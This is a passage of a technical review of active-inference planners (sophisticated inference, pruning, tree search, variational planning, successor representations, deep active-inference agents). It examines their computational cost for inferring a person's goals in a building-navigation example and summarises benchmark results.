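A program that evaluates a million paths per second would need less than half a second for the smallest total in the table and about 14 months for the largest. Merging the initial beliefs after the actor has read the noticeboard would reduce the number of calls from 3,600 to 1,584 and the longest time to six months.

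The building falls between the two halves of the table. Most steps along a corridor have only one outcome, opening a door has two, and stepping in front of the board has up to four. In a busier building, where people come and go and doors open and close, two outcomes per step would be a low estimate.

A depth of ten is reasonable. In the earlier example, the walk to the board and back takes six moves, and the actor then still has to reach a room. An actor who looks only six moves ahead can foresee returning to where it started, but not finding the object.

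Paul and colleagues calculate a much worse case, with eight actions, 15 steps and 100 hidden states, where any action may lead to any state. Evaluating fixed action sequences takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations, while sophisticated inference takes about 3.5 × 10⁴³. Letting plans depend on observations therefore requires more computation, unless the program can ignore most of the tree.

The building has only 1,500 combinations of cell and belief, so a tree with ten billion paths must visit the same combinations many times. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes expected free energy in advance for the whole set of belief states, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to depth.

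Storing results during the search also reduces computation, but makes the search somewhat less accurate. In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) tested sophisticated inference on a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, the same size as the building. The agent has to find food, water and a place to sleep, whose locations change with a hidden season. At a depth of five, searching without stored values took about 28 times as much computation, but the agent survived longer because the stored values were sometimes wrong.

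### Pruning the tree

Friston and colleagues make the search practical by cutting off unlikely branches. The program stops following an outcome if the actor gives it a probability below a threshold, such as 1/16, and stops following an action if the actor would choose it with a probability below the same threshold.

One test of the planner used an 8 × 8 maze in which a rat must get round a barrier to reach the centre. Five actions and 64 locations make 320 combinations per step, or about 10 billion paths over four steps. The program usually evaluated several hundred of these, in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer. Comparing that with 10 billion is a bit misleading, because a rat that knows where it is and where each step leads has only 5⁴ = 625 possible paths. At 0.3 seconds per call, an observer of an actor who looks only four steps ahead would still need 18 minutes for 3,600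 calls.

Pruning can also remove the best plan. Paul and colleagues point out that a search that stops at an improbable action may miss a preferred outcome further along that branch.

This can bring back the noticeboard error. Suppose the actor has ruled out room 1, which is next to the board, but can't decide among the three rooms in the opposite direction, and that its preferences penalise distance from the rooms it is considering. A step towards the board is now a step away from all of them. In the earlier corridor example at β = 1, a step in the wrong direction had a probability of 0.06, just below 1/16, so the program drops that step before its search reaches the board two steps further on. At β = 0.5 the same step has a probability of about 0.12, so the program keeps it and, absurdly, only the more careless actor can plan to read the board.

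Discarding outcomes below a probability threshold causes a similar problem. If a noticeboard might name any of 20 equally likely rooms, each reading has a probability of 1/20, and a threshold of 1/16 applied literally would discard them all. The threshold therefore has to fall as the number of outcomes rises, so the planner searches more of the tree. With a threshold fixed at 1/16, an actor who is 95% sure of something also never plans for being wrong, however much is at stake.

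These errors matter more to an observer than to a robot that is only choosing its own actions, because the robot needs just one good action and may find it despite the pruning. The observer compares probabilities across 180 hypotheses, and pruning distorts them by different amounts depending on the goal, the belief and the precision. People probably prune too, but the observer wouldn't know the right threshold for a given person either.

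The preferences also affect how deep the search must go. Friston and colleagues' rat prefers locations closer to the centre. It gets stuck behind the barrier when it plans up to three steps ahead, but finds the way round when it plans four. In a similar grid, Paul and colleagues show that an agent whose only preference is for the goal itself has to plan all eight steps, because every action looks equally good until the goal is within planning range. There are 390,625 possible action sequences over eight steps, compared with 625 over four. A modeller can avoid the deeper search by writing preferences that guide the agent towards the goal, but this requires working out part of the route in advance, separately for each goal.

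### Where the cost comes from

The equivalence mentioned earlier, which Cooper and Velasquez proved in July 2026, suggests that expected free energy is not the source of all this computation, even though its formula is more complicated than a sum of rewards. Their proof concerns ρ-POMDPs, which are ordinary POMDPs with an extra reward, ρ, that depends on the actor's belief.

In the simplest version, the actor may look as often as it likes, at a cost, and then makes one final choice. The recursive expected free energy of looking is

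G(look) = cost − information gain + E[minₐ G(b′, a)]

Now define the value V as −G. Changing all the signs turns the minimum into a maximum:

V(look) = −cost + information gain + E[maxₐ V(b′, a)]

This is the Bellman equation for a POMDP in which the actor receives a bonus equal to the information gain. The bonus has a weight of 1 when information is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In both versions, the actor receives only the expected reward for the final choice, so the two planners are equivalent at the last step and therefore at every earlier step.

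The result applies only to a planner that always takes the action with the lowest score, without Boltzmann noise, and that uses rewards directly instead of a distribution over preferred observations. Looking must also leave the hidden fact unchanged. Cooper and Velasquez extend the proof to what they call factored-observation problems, in which the actor can also move around, as long as neither moving nor looking changes what is hidden. The building meets this condition because reading a noticeboard doesn't move the object. A search for a colleague who is also walking around would not meet it, nor would a test that uses up the sample.

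Within these limits, the only extra work for an active-inference planner is calculating the information gain. This is a short calculation on beliefs the program has already computed, and in the building it uses only four numbers per belief. Removing it would still leave all ten billion paths at depth ten. The computation is large because the program plans over beliefs, and free energy adds little to it.

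Cooper and Velasquez ran into the same limit in their own experiments, where exact search was practical only to a depth of two or three when the agent had more than three ways to look. In RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a robot inspects rocks from a distance before deciding which to collect, a depth of three was infeasible on an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks. At a depth of two, the planners with and without the information bonus earned the same average reward.

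### Information as a substitute for depth

The information bonus can still save computation by letting a shallow search find plans that would otherwise require a deeper one. If the actor is three steps from the noticeboard and no room is within reach, a reward-only actor who looks three steps ahead has no reason to prefer any direction. An active-inference actor with the same search depth sees that one path ends in front of the board and gains 1.39 nats. A reward-only actor would need to look ahead to the walk back and the arrival at the right room, perhaps ten steps in all, to find the same detour worthwhile. With two outcomes per step, a ten-step search has ten billion paths, compared with a thousand for three steps.

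Cooper and Velasquez found this kind of effect in Tileworld, a task in which a target is hidden in one cell of a grid. Each scan has a reward of −1 and indicates which half of the grid contains the target, but is right only 80% of the time. Collecting from the correct cell has a reward of 10, and collecting from a wrong one has a reward of −50. On an 8 × 8 grid with a horizon of two, the active-inference planner succeeded in 66.5% of episodes and the reward-only planner in 2.5%. The reward-only planner's horizon was too short to include enough scans to make a guess worthwhile, so it guessed with almost no information.

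On a 6 × 6 grid the gap disappeared, with success rates of 72.8% for active inference and 73.7% for reward-only planning. With fewer cells to rule out, a couple of scans improve the odds enough to be worth making, so the reward-only planner scans about as often as the active-inference planner. The large benefit of the bonus therefore appeared only when the grid became slightly too big for reward-only planning to work.

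The other tasks fit this explanation fairly well. In a diagnosis task with four possible conditions, two tests and a planning horizon of three, active inference succeeded 97.1% of the time and reward-only planning 89.2%. In the Tiger problem, a classic benchmark with only one way to gather information, both succeeded 99.5% of the time. Discounting future rewards removed active inference's advantage. In the diagnosis task, the advantage fell from 7.8 percentage points without discounting to 1.0 at a discount factor of 0.95, and became a small disadvantage at 0.90.

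A weight of 1 is not always best, either. With a weight of 100, the same kind of planner solved 98% of the 8 × 8 grids, but it scanned so often that it received less reward. Even with a weight of 1, the active-inference planner gathered too much information in a simple task with two hidden states, where a right answer adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 1 and each observation subtracts 0.1. It averaged 5.55 observations and a reward of 0.39, while the reward-only planner averaged 3.22 observations and a reward of 0.49. In Hodson and colleagues' foraging task, an agent that already knew how the seasons affected the locations of food and water also survived longer without the information term, probably because the term made it go too often to a hill from which it could see the season.

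Cooper and Velasquez present the fixed weight on the information bonus as an advantage because modellers don't have to tune it for each new task. But modellers arguably have to tune the scale of the rewards instead, because the planner treats one point of reward as equal to one nat, and points are an arbitrary unit. If every reward and cost were ten times as large, the same information bonus would matter a tenth as much. In 100 randomly generated two-state tasks, a weight of 1 was close to the best choice in only 9% of cases at a horizon of one and 32% at a horizon of three.

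For goal inference, the planner's weight on information should reflect how much the observed person values information, rather than maximize reward. Someone who walks six extra steps to check a noticeboard may be very curious, or may hate opening the wrong door. The observer has to either fix in advance how many steps a nat of information is worth to that person, or infer it. Inferring it from three possible values would increase the number of hypotheses from 180 to 540.

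### A tree for two agents

So far the actor has been alone in the building. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, extended sophisticated inference to an agent that plans around another agent. It keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its model of what the other believes, so it can represent the other as mistaken. For each step into the future, the search has five stages:

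1. The agent works out which actions the other is likely to take, given the other's beliefs and goal.
2. For each of these, it updates its own view of the world and considers its own possible actions.
3. It predicts what it would observe and what it would then believe.
4. It predicts what the other would observe and believe.
5. It works back through the tree, averaging over the other's actions, and chooses its own.

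To look further ahead, the program starts again from the first stage at each leaf of the tree. It prunes improbable actions and observations, as the single-agent version does.

Pitliya and colleagues tested the method on a 3 × 3 grid with a horizon of three. In one task, two agents start in opposite corners and want to swap places. Two ordinary agents take the diagonal, collide in the centre and stay stuck. An agent with the two-agent planner expects the other to take the centre and walks around the edge. In the other task, both agents know about the same apple. Two ordinary agents go for it and one gets nothing. An agent with the two-agent planner leaves that apple to the other and finds one elsewhere.

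These are only illustrations, because Pitliya and colleagues report no success rates over repeated runs and leave such tests to future work. The agent also reasons only about what the other believes about the world, not about what the other believes about the agent.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. The collision task has nine actions, including diagonal steps, so one agent has 9³ = 729 sequences of three moves. Two agents have 81 joint actions per step and 531,441 joint sequences. A third agent would raise the number of joint sequences to 387 million, before counting observations.

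The method starts from a known goal and predicts what the other agent will do, so despite its name, it does not infer what that agent wants. This prediction is the inner loop of goal inference. A robot that shares the building with a person would still need the outer loop over possible goals and initial beliefs. With four goals and 15 initial beliefs, it would have to grow 60 trees at every move. Even with only the building's five actions and a horizon of three, each tree has 15,625 joint sequences, for a total of nearly a million per move for one person whose precision the robot already knows.

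## Cutting the cost of active-inference planning without training

Several methods avoid much of the repeated work in a deep search tree without training a neural network. Each has a drawback that is often worse for an observer inferring goals than for a robot planning its own moves.

### Planning backwards from the horizon

The most direct remedy is to compute each value once and store it in a table. Paul and colleagues do this with dynamic programming, the technique behind value iteration. Their program starts at the last step of the plan, where it scores every action in every state by its risk and converts the scores into action probabilities with the softmax formula. It then works back one step at a time to the present. At each earlier step, an action's score is its own risk plus the average score of the actor's possible next actions, which the program reads from the entries it has just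 filled in.

For |S| states, |A| actions and a horizon of T steps, the table has |S| × |A| × T entries. With 100 states, 4 actions and 30 steps, that is 12,000. By the formulas in the same article, scoring every fixed sequence would take about 10²⁰ calculations and a full tree search about 10⁷⁸. The article prints 10³, 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁸ for the three methods, which don't follow from its formulas. The figure of 12,000 slightly understates the work, because filling in an entry means averaging over the possible next states. If any state could follow any other, the work would be 100 times greater.

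These reductions were calculated from formulas, not measured by timing the planners. Paul and colleagues compared the backward planner with standard learning algorithms on grids of 100, 400 and 900 cells. Planning 80 steps ahead, it performed about as well as Dyna-Q, which learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated with it. When the goal moved every ten episodes, the backward planner did better, since only its preferences had to be replaced. This is encouraging for an observer, who constantly has to switch between goals.

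However, the table has a row for each state and none for beliefs. Paul and colleagues derive the cost for an actor who sees the full state, and they leave the ambiguity term out of the recursion for simplicity. Some of their grids were partially observable, with 25% noise in both the agent's movements and its view of its position. In those grids, the agent estimated where it was and then looked up an action. It didn't consider how a future observation might change that estimate, so in the building it would have no reason to visit the noticeboard. Restoring the ambiguity term wouldn't help, because ambiguity is zero both at the board and in the corridor. An observer using this planner would therefore repeat the noticeboard error.

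The same recursion works over beliefs if there are few enough of them. Suppose the actor from the earlier one-step example always picks the lowest score. With one step to go, moving in front of the board scores 0.22 and any other move scores 1.61. With two steps to go and the board two cells away, stepping towards it scores 1.61 + 0.22 = 1.83 and stepping away scores 3.22. Each additional step in the recursion makes the actor prefer moving towards the board from one cell further away. Reading the board changes the actor's belief, which moves it to a different row of the table, so the planner never counts the same information twice.

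In the building, this table takes 150,000 updates per goal, or 450,000 with three precisions, the same number as the soft Boltzmann planner over belief states. The table for one goal and precision works for all 15 initial beliefs and every move of the walk. For a single planner call, a tree of depth ten has 9.8 million paths, even if each action has only one outcome.

### When the table gets too big

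The table is small because the actor's belief is always one of 15 sets of rooms. Suppose an errand needs five objects, and each could be in any of the four rooms. The actor's belief about each object is one of 15 sets, so there are up to 15⁵ = 759,375 combinations. With 100 cells, that makes about 76 million pairs of belief and cell, and 20 steps take 7.6 billion updates for one errand and one precision. At a million updates per second, the program takes about two hours.

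An actor planning its own errand has a much easier problem, since it knows what it believes. Suppose it starts with no idea where anything is, opening a room reveals everything inside, and the noticeboard lists all five objects. It can then reach only 2,415 beliefs:

- 1 before it opens any room
- 124 after opening one room, with something still missing
- 1,266 after opening two rooms, with something still missing
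- 1,024 in which it knows where everything is

Planning over these takes 24 million updates, or 24 seconds. The observer doesn't know where the actor started, and the beliefs reachable from all possible starting points fill the whole list of 759,375. A planner that is fast enough for the actor can therefore be about 300 times slower for the observer. Both counts would be higher if they included which objects the actor has already picked up. The observer can avoid much of the slowdown by ruling out unlikely starting points. With twenty plausible initial beliefs, the list would contain roughly 50,000 beliefs.

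A small table is also not enough when information is unreliable, even with a single object. If the noticeboard were a faulty screen that showed the right room 80% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, crossing out rooms would no longer be enough, because the actor's belief would depend on how often it had seen each name. Up to 20 readings could then produce 5,781 different beliefs from one starting point. Merging similar beliefs would reduce that number but introduce errors in the predicted moves.

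### Growing only part of the tree

Monte Carlo tree search, which the earlier chess model used, starts from the actor's current belief, so it doesn't need a list of beliefs. It let programs play Go well while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, and several research groups have adapted it to active inference.

In the version by Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Branching Time Active Inference*, growing the tree means extending the actor's model of the world, one possible future at a time. The program repeats four steps:

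1. It walks down the tree from the present, choosing at each fork the branch with the best combination of average score and a bonus for branches it has rarely visited.
2. At the end of the branch, it adds a new future state by trying another action.
3. It scores the new state.
4. It uses the score to update the other states along the branch.

The last step can either add up scores towards the tips of the branches, which gives a planner related to standard active inference, or send them back towards the root, which gives one related to sophisticated inference.

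Standard active inference stores in memory a prediction for every state at every step of every sequence, which is 39 billion numbers for the building's 400 states and ten moves. The branching version stores only (K + t) × |S| numbers, where K is how many times the program has extended the tree, t is the current time step and |S| is the number of states. With 1,000 extensions on the 20th move, that is 408,000 numbers. The formula doesn't give the number of extensions needed for a good plan, which depends on the problem.

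In *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021) tested a similar algorithm on harder problems. Monte Carlo programs usually evaluate a new state by playing random moves from it. Maisto and colleagues instead use the state's expected free energy, which already includes the value of information. They also choose branches at random, with Boltzmann probabilities, so a branch with a poor score might still be explored further.

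One test is designed to mislead planners that rely on sampling. At each of D steps, the agent can stop and collect a reward or continue. The reward for stopping starts just below the maximum and shrinks with each step, but an agent that continues to the end gets the maximum. A standard Monte Carlo planner stopped early even with D = 10. The active-inference version reached the end, although less reliably as D grew to 100 and 1,000. The agent could see the full state throughout, so the test measures the planner's search but not how it handles uncertainty.

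RockSample does involve uncertainty, because the robot's sensor becomes less accurate with distance. The two problems below have 12,544 and 247,808 states. The scores are average discounted rewards, and the other planners' scores come from an earlier study. POMCP and DESPOT search by sampling while the robot moves, and SARSOP computes its policy in advance.

| Planner | 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks |
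|---|---|---|
| Active-inference tree search | 18.55 | 15.84 |
| POMCP | 16.80 | 18.64 |
| DESPOT | 20.93 | 21.75 |
| SARSOP | 21.47 | 21.56 |

Maisto and colleagues describe their results as comparable with the state of the art, and point out that their planner isn't designed to maximise discounted reward. Still, it falls behind the other planners on the larger problem, where their results stay level or improve. The method does search deeply, looking about 19 steps ahead with some 1,350 simulations per move on the smaller grid and 3,200 on the larger one. Cooper and Velasquez, by comparison, found exact search to a depth of three infeasible on a problem of the larger size.

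The first of two shortcuts that make this possible is to branch the tree only on actions. Each node holds the belief the actor predicts without knowing what it will observe along the way. This makes the tree much smaller, but, as with fixed sequences, later actions in a plan can't depend on what the actor observes.

The second shortcut is a set of hand-written rules that steer the search towards promising rocks, towards checking doubtful ones, and finally towards the exit. Without the rules, the scores dropped to 13.43 and 6.15, partly because memory limits then restricted the search to a depth of about seven steps on the smaller grid and three on the larger. Such rules are awkward for an observer because they encode much of what a sensible actor would do, and the modeller would have to write them for each possible goal, including goals that no sensible actor would have.

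### Planning as one large optimisation

A third approach doesn't use the tree. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes the actor's whole future, including its actions, with a single probability distribution, and adjusts that distribution to minimise variational free energy. Ordinary planning as inference is similar but places no value on information. The paper adds three "epistemic priors", which favour keeping several future states open, reaching states that give clear observations, and learning about fixed but unknown facts. With these priors, minimising variational free energy balances the expected free energy of the actor's plans against a penalty for changing its beliefs.

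Writing out the full distribution takes too much memory. For a small T-shaped maze with five locations, four actions and a horizon of four, it contains 180,256 numbers. The researchers therefore split the distribution into a separate piece for each time step, so its size grows in proportion to the horizon. Counted the same way, the split distribution for the maze contains fewer than 1,000 numbers.

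The split version reached the right goal in all 200 episodes of the Reactivity Maze, where moves can go wrong and a cue shows which of two goals is right. Sophisticated inference reached it in 94% of episodes, and a planner that scores fixed action sequences did so in 61%. The split version's actions depend on the state the actor has reached, so it can plan for moves that go wrong without building a search tree. But it could plan for each possible reading of a noticeboard only if the reading were part of the state.

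The largest test is DoorKey, from the MiniGrid collection of tasks. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 6 × 6 area, but it sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. There are too many possible states and observations for the standard active-inference software to list. The researchers compared three versions of the planner over 100 episodes, with a horizon of 20:

| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
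|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, assuming success | 4% | 34.3 |
| With a correction for assumed good luck | 89% | 27.3 |
| With epistemic priors | 89% | 30.7 |

The epistemic priors did not change the success rate, probably because the key and the door come into view as the agent walks around. The experiment shows that the method can run on a problem of this size, but it gives no evidence that curiosity helps there.

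Each move took 3,000 rounds of optimisation, and each round adjusted the distribution over all 20 future steps. A robot therefore needs 60,000 rounds for a 20-move walk, and an observer who repeats them for 180 hypotheses needs 10.8 million.

Message passing does this kind of optimisation through local updates, in which each part of the model sends a summary to its neighbours. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) derives such updates for active inference. The amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the horizon, but it grows with the square of the number of states. The largest part of the computation considers every combination of current state, next state, action and hidden fact. In the building, that is 100 × 100 × 5 × 4 = 200,000 combinations per planned step, or 4 million for one pass over 20 steps. The calculation that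 makes the actor curious adds only 5 readings × 100 cells × 4 rooms = 2,000 per step, which also suggests that expected free energy itself is a small part of the computation.

So message passing takes more work than the belief table in the original building, even before the updates have converged. For the errand with five objects, a pass takes about a billion operations, compared with 7.6 billion for the table, because it covers the 1,024 possible arrangements of the objects instead of the 759,375 possible beliefs about them. But the result holds for only one initial belief, so the advantage disappears if an observer has to consider eight or more. With the ten doors that can be open or shut, a single planned step would take 210 billion operations, unless the program skipped the many impossible transitions.

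Nuijten and Lukashchuk acknowledge that the quadratic growth in computation is limiting for environments such as MiniGrid, and suggest dividing the states into a hierarchy. Their paper is purely theoretical. The updates are exact only if the model has no loops, but a hidden fact that affects many time steps, such as which room holds the object, creates loops.

### Planning from room to room

A person crossing a building probably thinks about which corridor to take before thinking about individual steps. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, give an active-inference agent a similar two-level plan. They start from the successor representation, a matrix M that records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, given where it is now:

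M = (I − γT)⁻¹

T contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent picks actions at random, I is the identity matrix, and γ gives less weight to visits further in the future. To score a state, the program adds up the one-step expected free energy of all states, weighted by the entries of M. Because M doesn't depend on the goal, only the one-step values change when the goal changes, and the agent can head for the new goal immediately.

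The program then groups states that often lead to each other. In simple grids, these groups coincide with rooms. For each pair of neighbouring groups, the program stores a routine for getting from anywhere in the first to the entrance of the second. The agent plans a sequence of groups and uses the routines to carry out the individual steps.

In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the two-level agent reached the top in 8 planning steps, while a one-level agent with the same kind of matrix took 105. In a U-shaped maze, the two-level agent took 4 steps and the one-level agent took 135. These figures count decisions rather than computation and exclude the work of preparing the routines. A better argument for the hierarchy is that it still works over long distances. In the largest maze, the two-level agent reached all six goals, while the one-level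 agent reached none because the differences in value between neighbouring cells had become too small to follow.

The agents in these experiments learned M by exploring, but an observer with a floor plan can calculate it. For the building's 100 cells, calculating M by matrix inversion takes around a million operations and only has to be done once. Each goal then takes at most 10,000 multiplications. This is no better than value iteration for four goals, but it would take much less computation for thousands of possible goals, especially if each goal is a single cell, because its values are then a column of M.

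The main drawback is that the agent plans from a single best guess about the state and doesn't anticipate learning anything. It still avoids places where observations are unclear. In a grid with five rooms, it took a longer route around a room with very noisy observations, and went straight through when the noise was reduced. Heavy noise also disrupts the grouping. When 80% of observations showed a neighbouring cell, the groups broke into pieces and the agent walked into walls or in circles.

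If an observer instead calculated M over the 1,500 pairs of cell and belief, reading the noticeboard would never appear to save any steps. The matrix assumes that the actor will move at random, whatever it knows, and a random walker is no more likely to find the object after reading the board than before. Only the separate bonus for information could explain a detour to the board. Random movement also distorts the values of ordinary routes, because a random walker easily misses a room at the end of a long corridor, while a purposeful walker would go straight to it.

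### From a fast planner to a fast observer

All of these experiments measure how well an agent acts. An observer also needs to reuse as much computation as possible from one hypothesis about the actor to the next. Gradients, which show how the probability of the observed moves would change if the actor's preferences changed slightly, help too. They let the observer adjust its estimates of many preferences at once, such as how much the actor dislikes walking, waiting and opening wrong doors, instead of trying values one at a time.

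| Planner | Reusable for another goal | Reusable for another initial belief | Gradients for preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward table over beliefs | Transition model and belief updates | The whole table | Yes |
| Tree search | Transition model | Transition model | Not reliable |
| Variational planning and message passing | Transition model | Transition model | Yes, once the updates have converged |
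| Successor matrix | The whole matrix | The whole matrix, but it ignores beliefs | Yes |

The backward table is built from sums, logarithms and softmax formulas, which all change smoothly with the preferences, so standard software can differentiate the whole calculation with a few times the computation needed to run it. The gradient is simpler with the successor matrix, because the values are weighted sums of the one-step scores. Variational planners can save some time by starting from the solution for a similar hypothesis. However, their epistemic priors depend on the distribution that the program is still adjusting, so stopping early gives a gradient for the wrong problem.

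Tree search is the hardest to invert. A small change in preferences can make the program explore a different branch, and the estimated probabilities then jump. The predicted beliefs in a tree don't depend on the goal, so an observer could in principle rescore the same tree with other preferences. But a tree built to plan a route to room 1 may barely cover the route to room 3.

The search also mostly examines moves that look good, so it provides the least information about moves that look bad. The observer needs that information to judge how unlikely a move would be for someone with a different goal. If the estimates make each of 20 moves 10% too probable under one goal, the odds shift in favour of that goal by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Running more simulations reduces such errors but adds computation to every one of the 3,600 calls.

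## Replacing planning or inference with a trained network

Amortization can remove much of this repeated computation in two places:

- **The actor's planner.** The network takes a cell, a belief, a goal and a precision, and returns the probabilities of the five actions. The observer still applies Bayes' rule to all 180 hypotheses, but each of the 3,600 planner calls becomes a quick network evaluation.
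- **The observer's posterior.** The network takes the whole walk and returns the probabilities of the goals in a single evaluation, with no planner calls at all.

Replacing the posterior saves more, but it is harder to check, because the observer no longer calculates how well each hypothesis explains the moves.

### The networks in a deep active-inference agent

Deep active inference uses neural networks where the standard version uses tables of probabilities. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, built such an agent piece by piece. The complete version has five networks:

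1. The encoder turns an image into a belief about the hidden state, in the form of a mean and a variance.
2. The decoder turns a hidden state back into an image.
3. The transition network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and an action.
4. The critic estimates the expected free energy of each action, including everything that follows it.
5. The policy network gives action probabilities directly.

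The encoder, decoder and transition network learn together. Their training loss penalises poor image reconstructions and differences between the state the transition network predicted and the state the encoder then infers. As in value iteration, the critic learns from its own estimates. Its target for an action is the score of the next step plus its discounted estimate for the steps after that. After training, one evaluation of the critic replaces a search tree.

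Early results were mixed. In Millidge's *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (2019), an agent balancing a pole sometimes put all its probability on one action and tipped the pole over. Leaving out the information term made little or no difference, apparently because the transition model became accurate long before the policy settled, so there was soon little left to learn. In 2020, Fountas and colleagues combined four networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Their policy network, which they call a habit, learns to imitate the search results and suggests which branches to explore. The search stops early when one action is clearly ahead. Champion and colleagues call this the most ambitious and complete implementation up to then, but they struggled to reproduce its results in one of its two environments.

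### The agent that kept going down

Champion and colleagues tested their own agents on dSprites, a task in which the agent sees an image of a square, an ellipse or a heart and moves it up, down, left or right. Squares belong in the bottom-left corner and the other shapes in the bottom-right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent gets a reward that is larger the closer the shape is to its correct corner, zero in the middle and negative on the wrong side. If the shape has not crossed after 50 moves, the agent loses a point.

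Most of the experiments used a version without the policy network. Write P for the next state that the transition network predicts, Q for the state that the encoder infers once the next image arrives, r for the reward and ψ for its weight. The critic learned one of five versions of expected free energy, each consisting of −ψr plus one of these terms:

| Added term | What the agent does by minimising it |
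|---|---|
| D[P ‖ Q] | Avoids observations that change its belief |
| D[Q ‖ P] | The same, with the divergence measured the other way round |
| H(P) − H(Q) | Avoids becoming more certain |
| H(Q) − H(P) | Seeks to become more certain |
| None | Maximises reward only |

The researchers tested each version with three ways of choosing actions: taking the action with the best score, sampling from a softmax of the scores, or acting at random with a probability that shrinks during training. No version solved the task with softmax sampling, perhaps because the scores were so close together that the agent acted almost at random. With the other two methods, only the version that maximised reward alone solved it. A standard deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action from the images, did better than all of them.

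The agent trained with D[P ‖ Q], which the researchers had considered the principled version, chose "down" almost every time. By repeating one action, it became very good at predicting the result, which kept the divergence small. "Down" was also the best single action to repeat, because it earns zero on average, while an agent that repeats any other action runs out of time and loses a point. In a further test, the researchers trained agents to maximise reward for 200,000 steps and then added a small fraction of the divergence to the objective. Adding even 1% of the divergence sharply reduced the reward.

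The complete agent did worse. Of 15 variants, 14 crashed with numerical errors. The other maximised only reward and performed no better than an agent acting at random.

The divergence has the wrong sign, so this apparent failure of curiosity comes from a penalty for learning. In the formula for expected free energy given earlier, the actor subtracts its expected information gain. Calculating that gain requires averaging over states and observations jointly, because each state makes some observations more likely than others. Champion and colleagues' estimate instead uses the belief that follows from the one image that actually arrived, and averages over predicted states as if they were independent of that image.

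The effect would be easy to see in the building example. With the correct sign and β = 1, the actor chooses the noticeboard four times as often as the bare corridor. If the information gain is added instead of subtracted, the noticeboard scores 3.00 and the corridor 1.61, so the actor chooses the noticeboard a quarter as often as the corridor.

One of the five versions, H(Q) − H(P), has the right sign. But that agent's training broke down numerically in the runs with a shrinking share of random actions, so the experiments hardly tested whether a correctly signed information term helps. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right formulation for deep active inference remains an open question. In small examples with exact tables, they found that the usual information term can encourage or discourage exploration, depending on how the modeller defines the distributions. Their 2024 paper didn't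 settle the question. They derived all four common formulas for expected free energy from one definition, but nobody has justified that definition, and one that has been justified gives only two of the four.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* argues that the term brings policies based on expected free energy close to the best possible policy under uncertainty, so dropping it is not an attractive solution.

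In the same experiments, an agent that moved at random learned to predict the environment very well, while the agent that solved the task learned a poor model of it because it mostly saw the results of good moves. A planner network trained only on successful behaviour is therefore weakest at predicting what would have happened after the moves the actor rejected, which an observer has to know to infer the actor's goal.

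### Later agents that do explore

The best evidence that researchers can overcome this failure comes from a wheeled robot. Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, had it drive to the place shown in a photograph, in a room of about 5 by 6 metres. Many parts of the room look alike because three of its walls are lined with desks and black chairs. For each decision, the system does the following:

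1. A diffusion model, which generates action sequences by gradually removing noise from random numbers, proposes eight sequences of 64 steps.
2. A world model imagines what the camera would show during each one.
3. The encoder works out what the robot would believe after seeing each imagined image.
4. The robot picks the sequence with the lowest expected free energy and carries out the first 32 steps.

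The information term compares the beliefs before and after an imagined image, and the system subtracts this term, as the theory requires. When the robot started facing the ambiguous chairs, it reached the goal in 78% of trials with the information term and 28% without it. When it started with a distinctive view, the rates were 72% with the term and 78% without it. Each group had only 18 trials, but the 50-percentage-point gap from the ambiguous start is unlikely to be due to chance.

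However, the balance between exploring and reaching the goal still follows a schedule set by hand, which raises the weight on the goal from about 0.08 to 3 regardless of what the robot has learned. The information term also measures uncertainty only roughly. For the same turn on the spot, it averaged 13.3 when the robot's location was ambiguous and 12.5 when it was clear. Yokozawa and colleagues suggest that a better world model would reduce the need for a schedule.

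Each decision took about five seconds, so 3,600 would take five hours. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) describes a much faster method for controlling a robot arm that moves balls and a pot lid. One network compresses 50-step movements into 64 abstract actions, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan, and another directly predicts the result of each action. Scoring all 64 took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 when the program simulated the steps one by one. Repeating the scoring 3,600 times would take about 9 seconds instead of more than 4 minutes. The robot succeeded in 70.7% of trials, compared with 24.4% for a diffusion policy trained to imitate demonstrations. On a second set of simulated tasks, the difference was small (37.5% against 34.8%), and the robot never managed to switch a light bulb on or off.

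This robot also explored only when the researchers set it to. In one test, it could either move a ball towards the goal or lift a pot's lid to see whether there was another ball inside. It lifted the lid after Fujii and Murata reduced the weight on the goal by a factor of a million. They did not test whether looking under the lid helped it finish a task.

Other recent work gives up part of the original scheme:

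- Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, give the transition network the parameters of the policy network as input, so that it can predict the situation at the end of a long horizon in one step. They then improve the policy by following the gradient of expected free energy. This removes the search tree, but an observer would have to optimise a separate policy for every goal.
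- Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, do without a learned transition model. Their agent learns the whole distribution of future rewards for each action. In seven tasks with soft robots, its average rank for speed of learning was 1.5, against 2.0 for the same algorithm without the active-inference part. But the reward is built into what the network learns, so it needs retraining for a new goal, and its exploration comes from uncertainty about rewards rather than about a hidden fact such as the right room.

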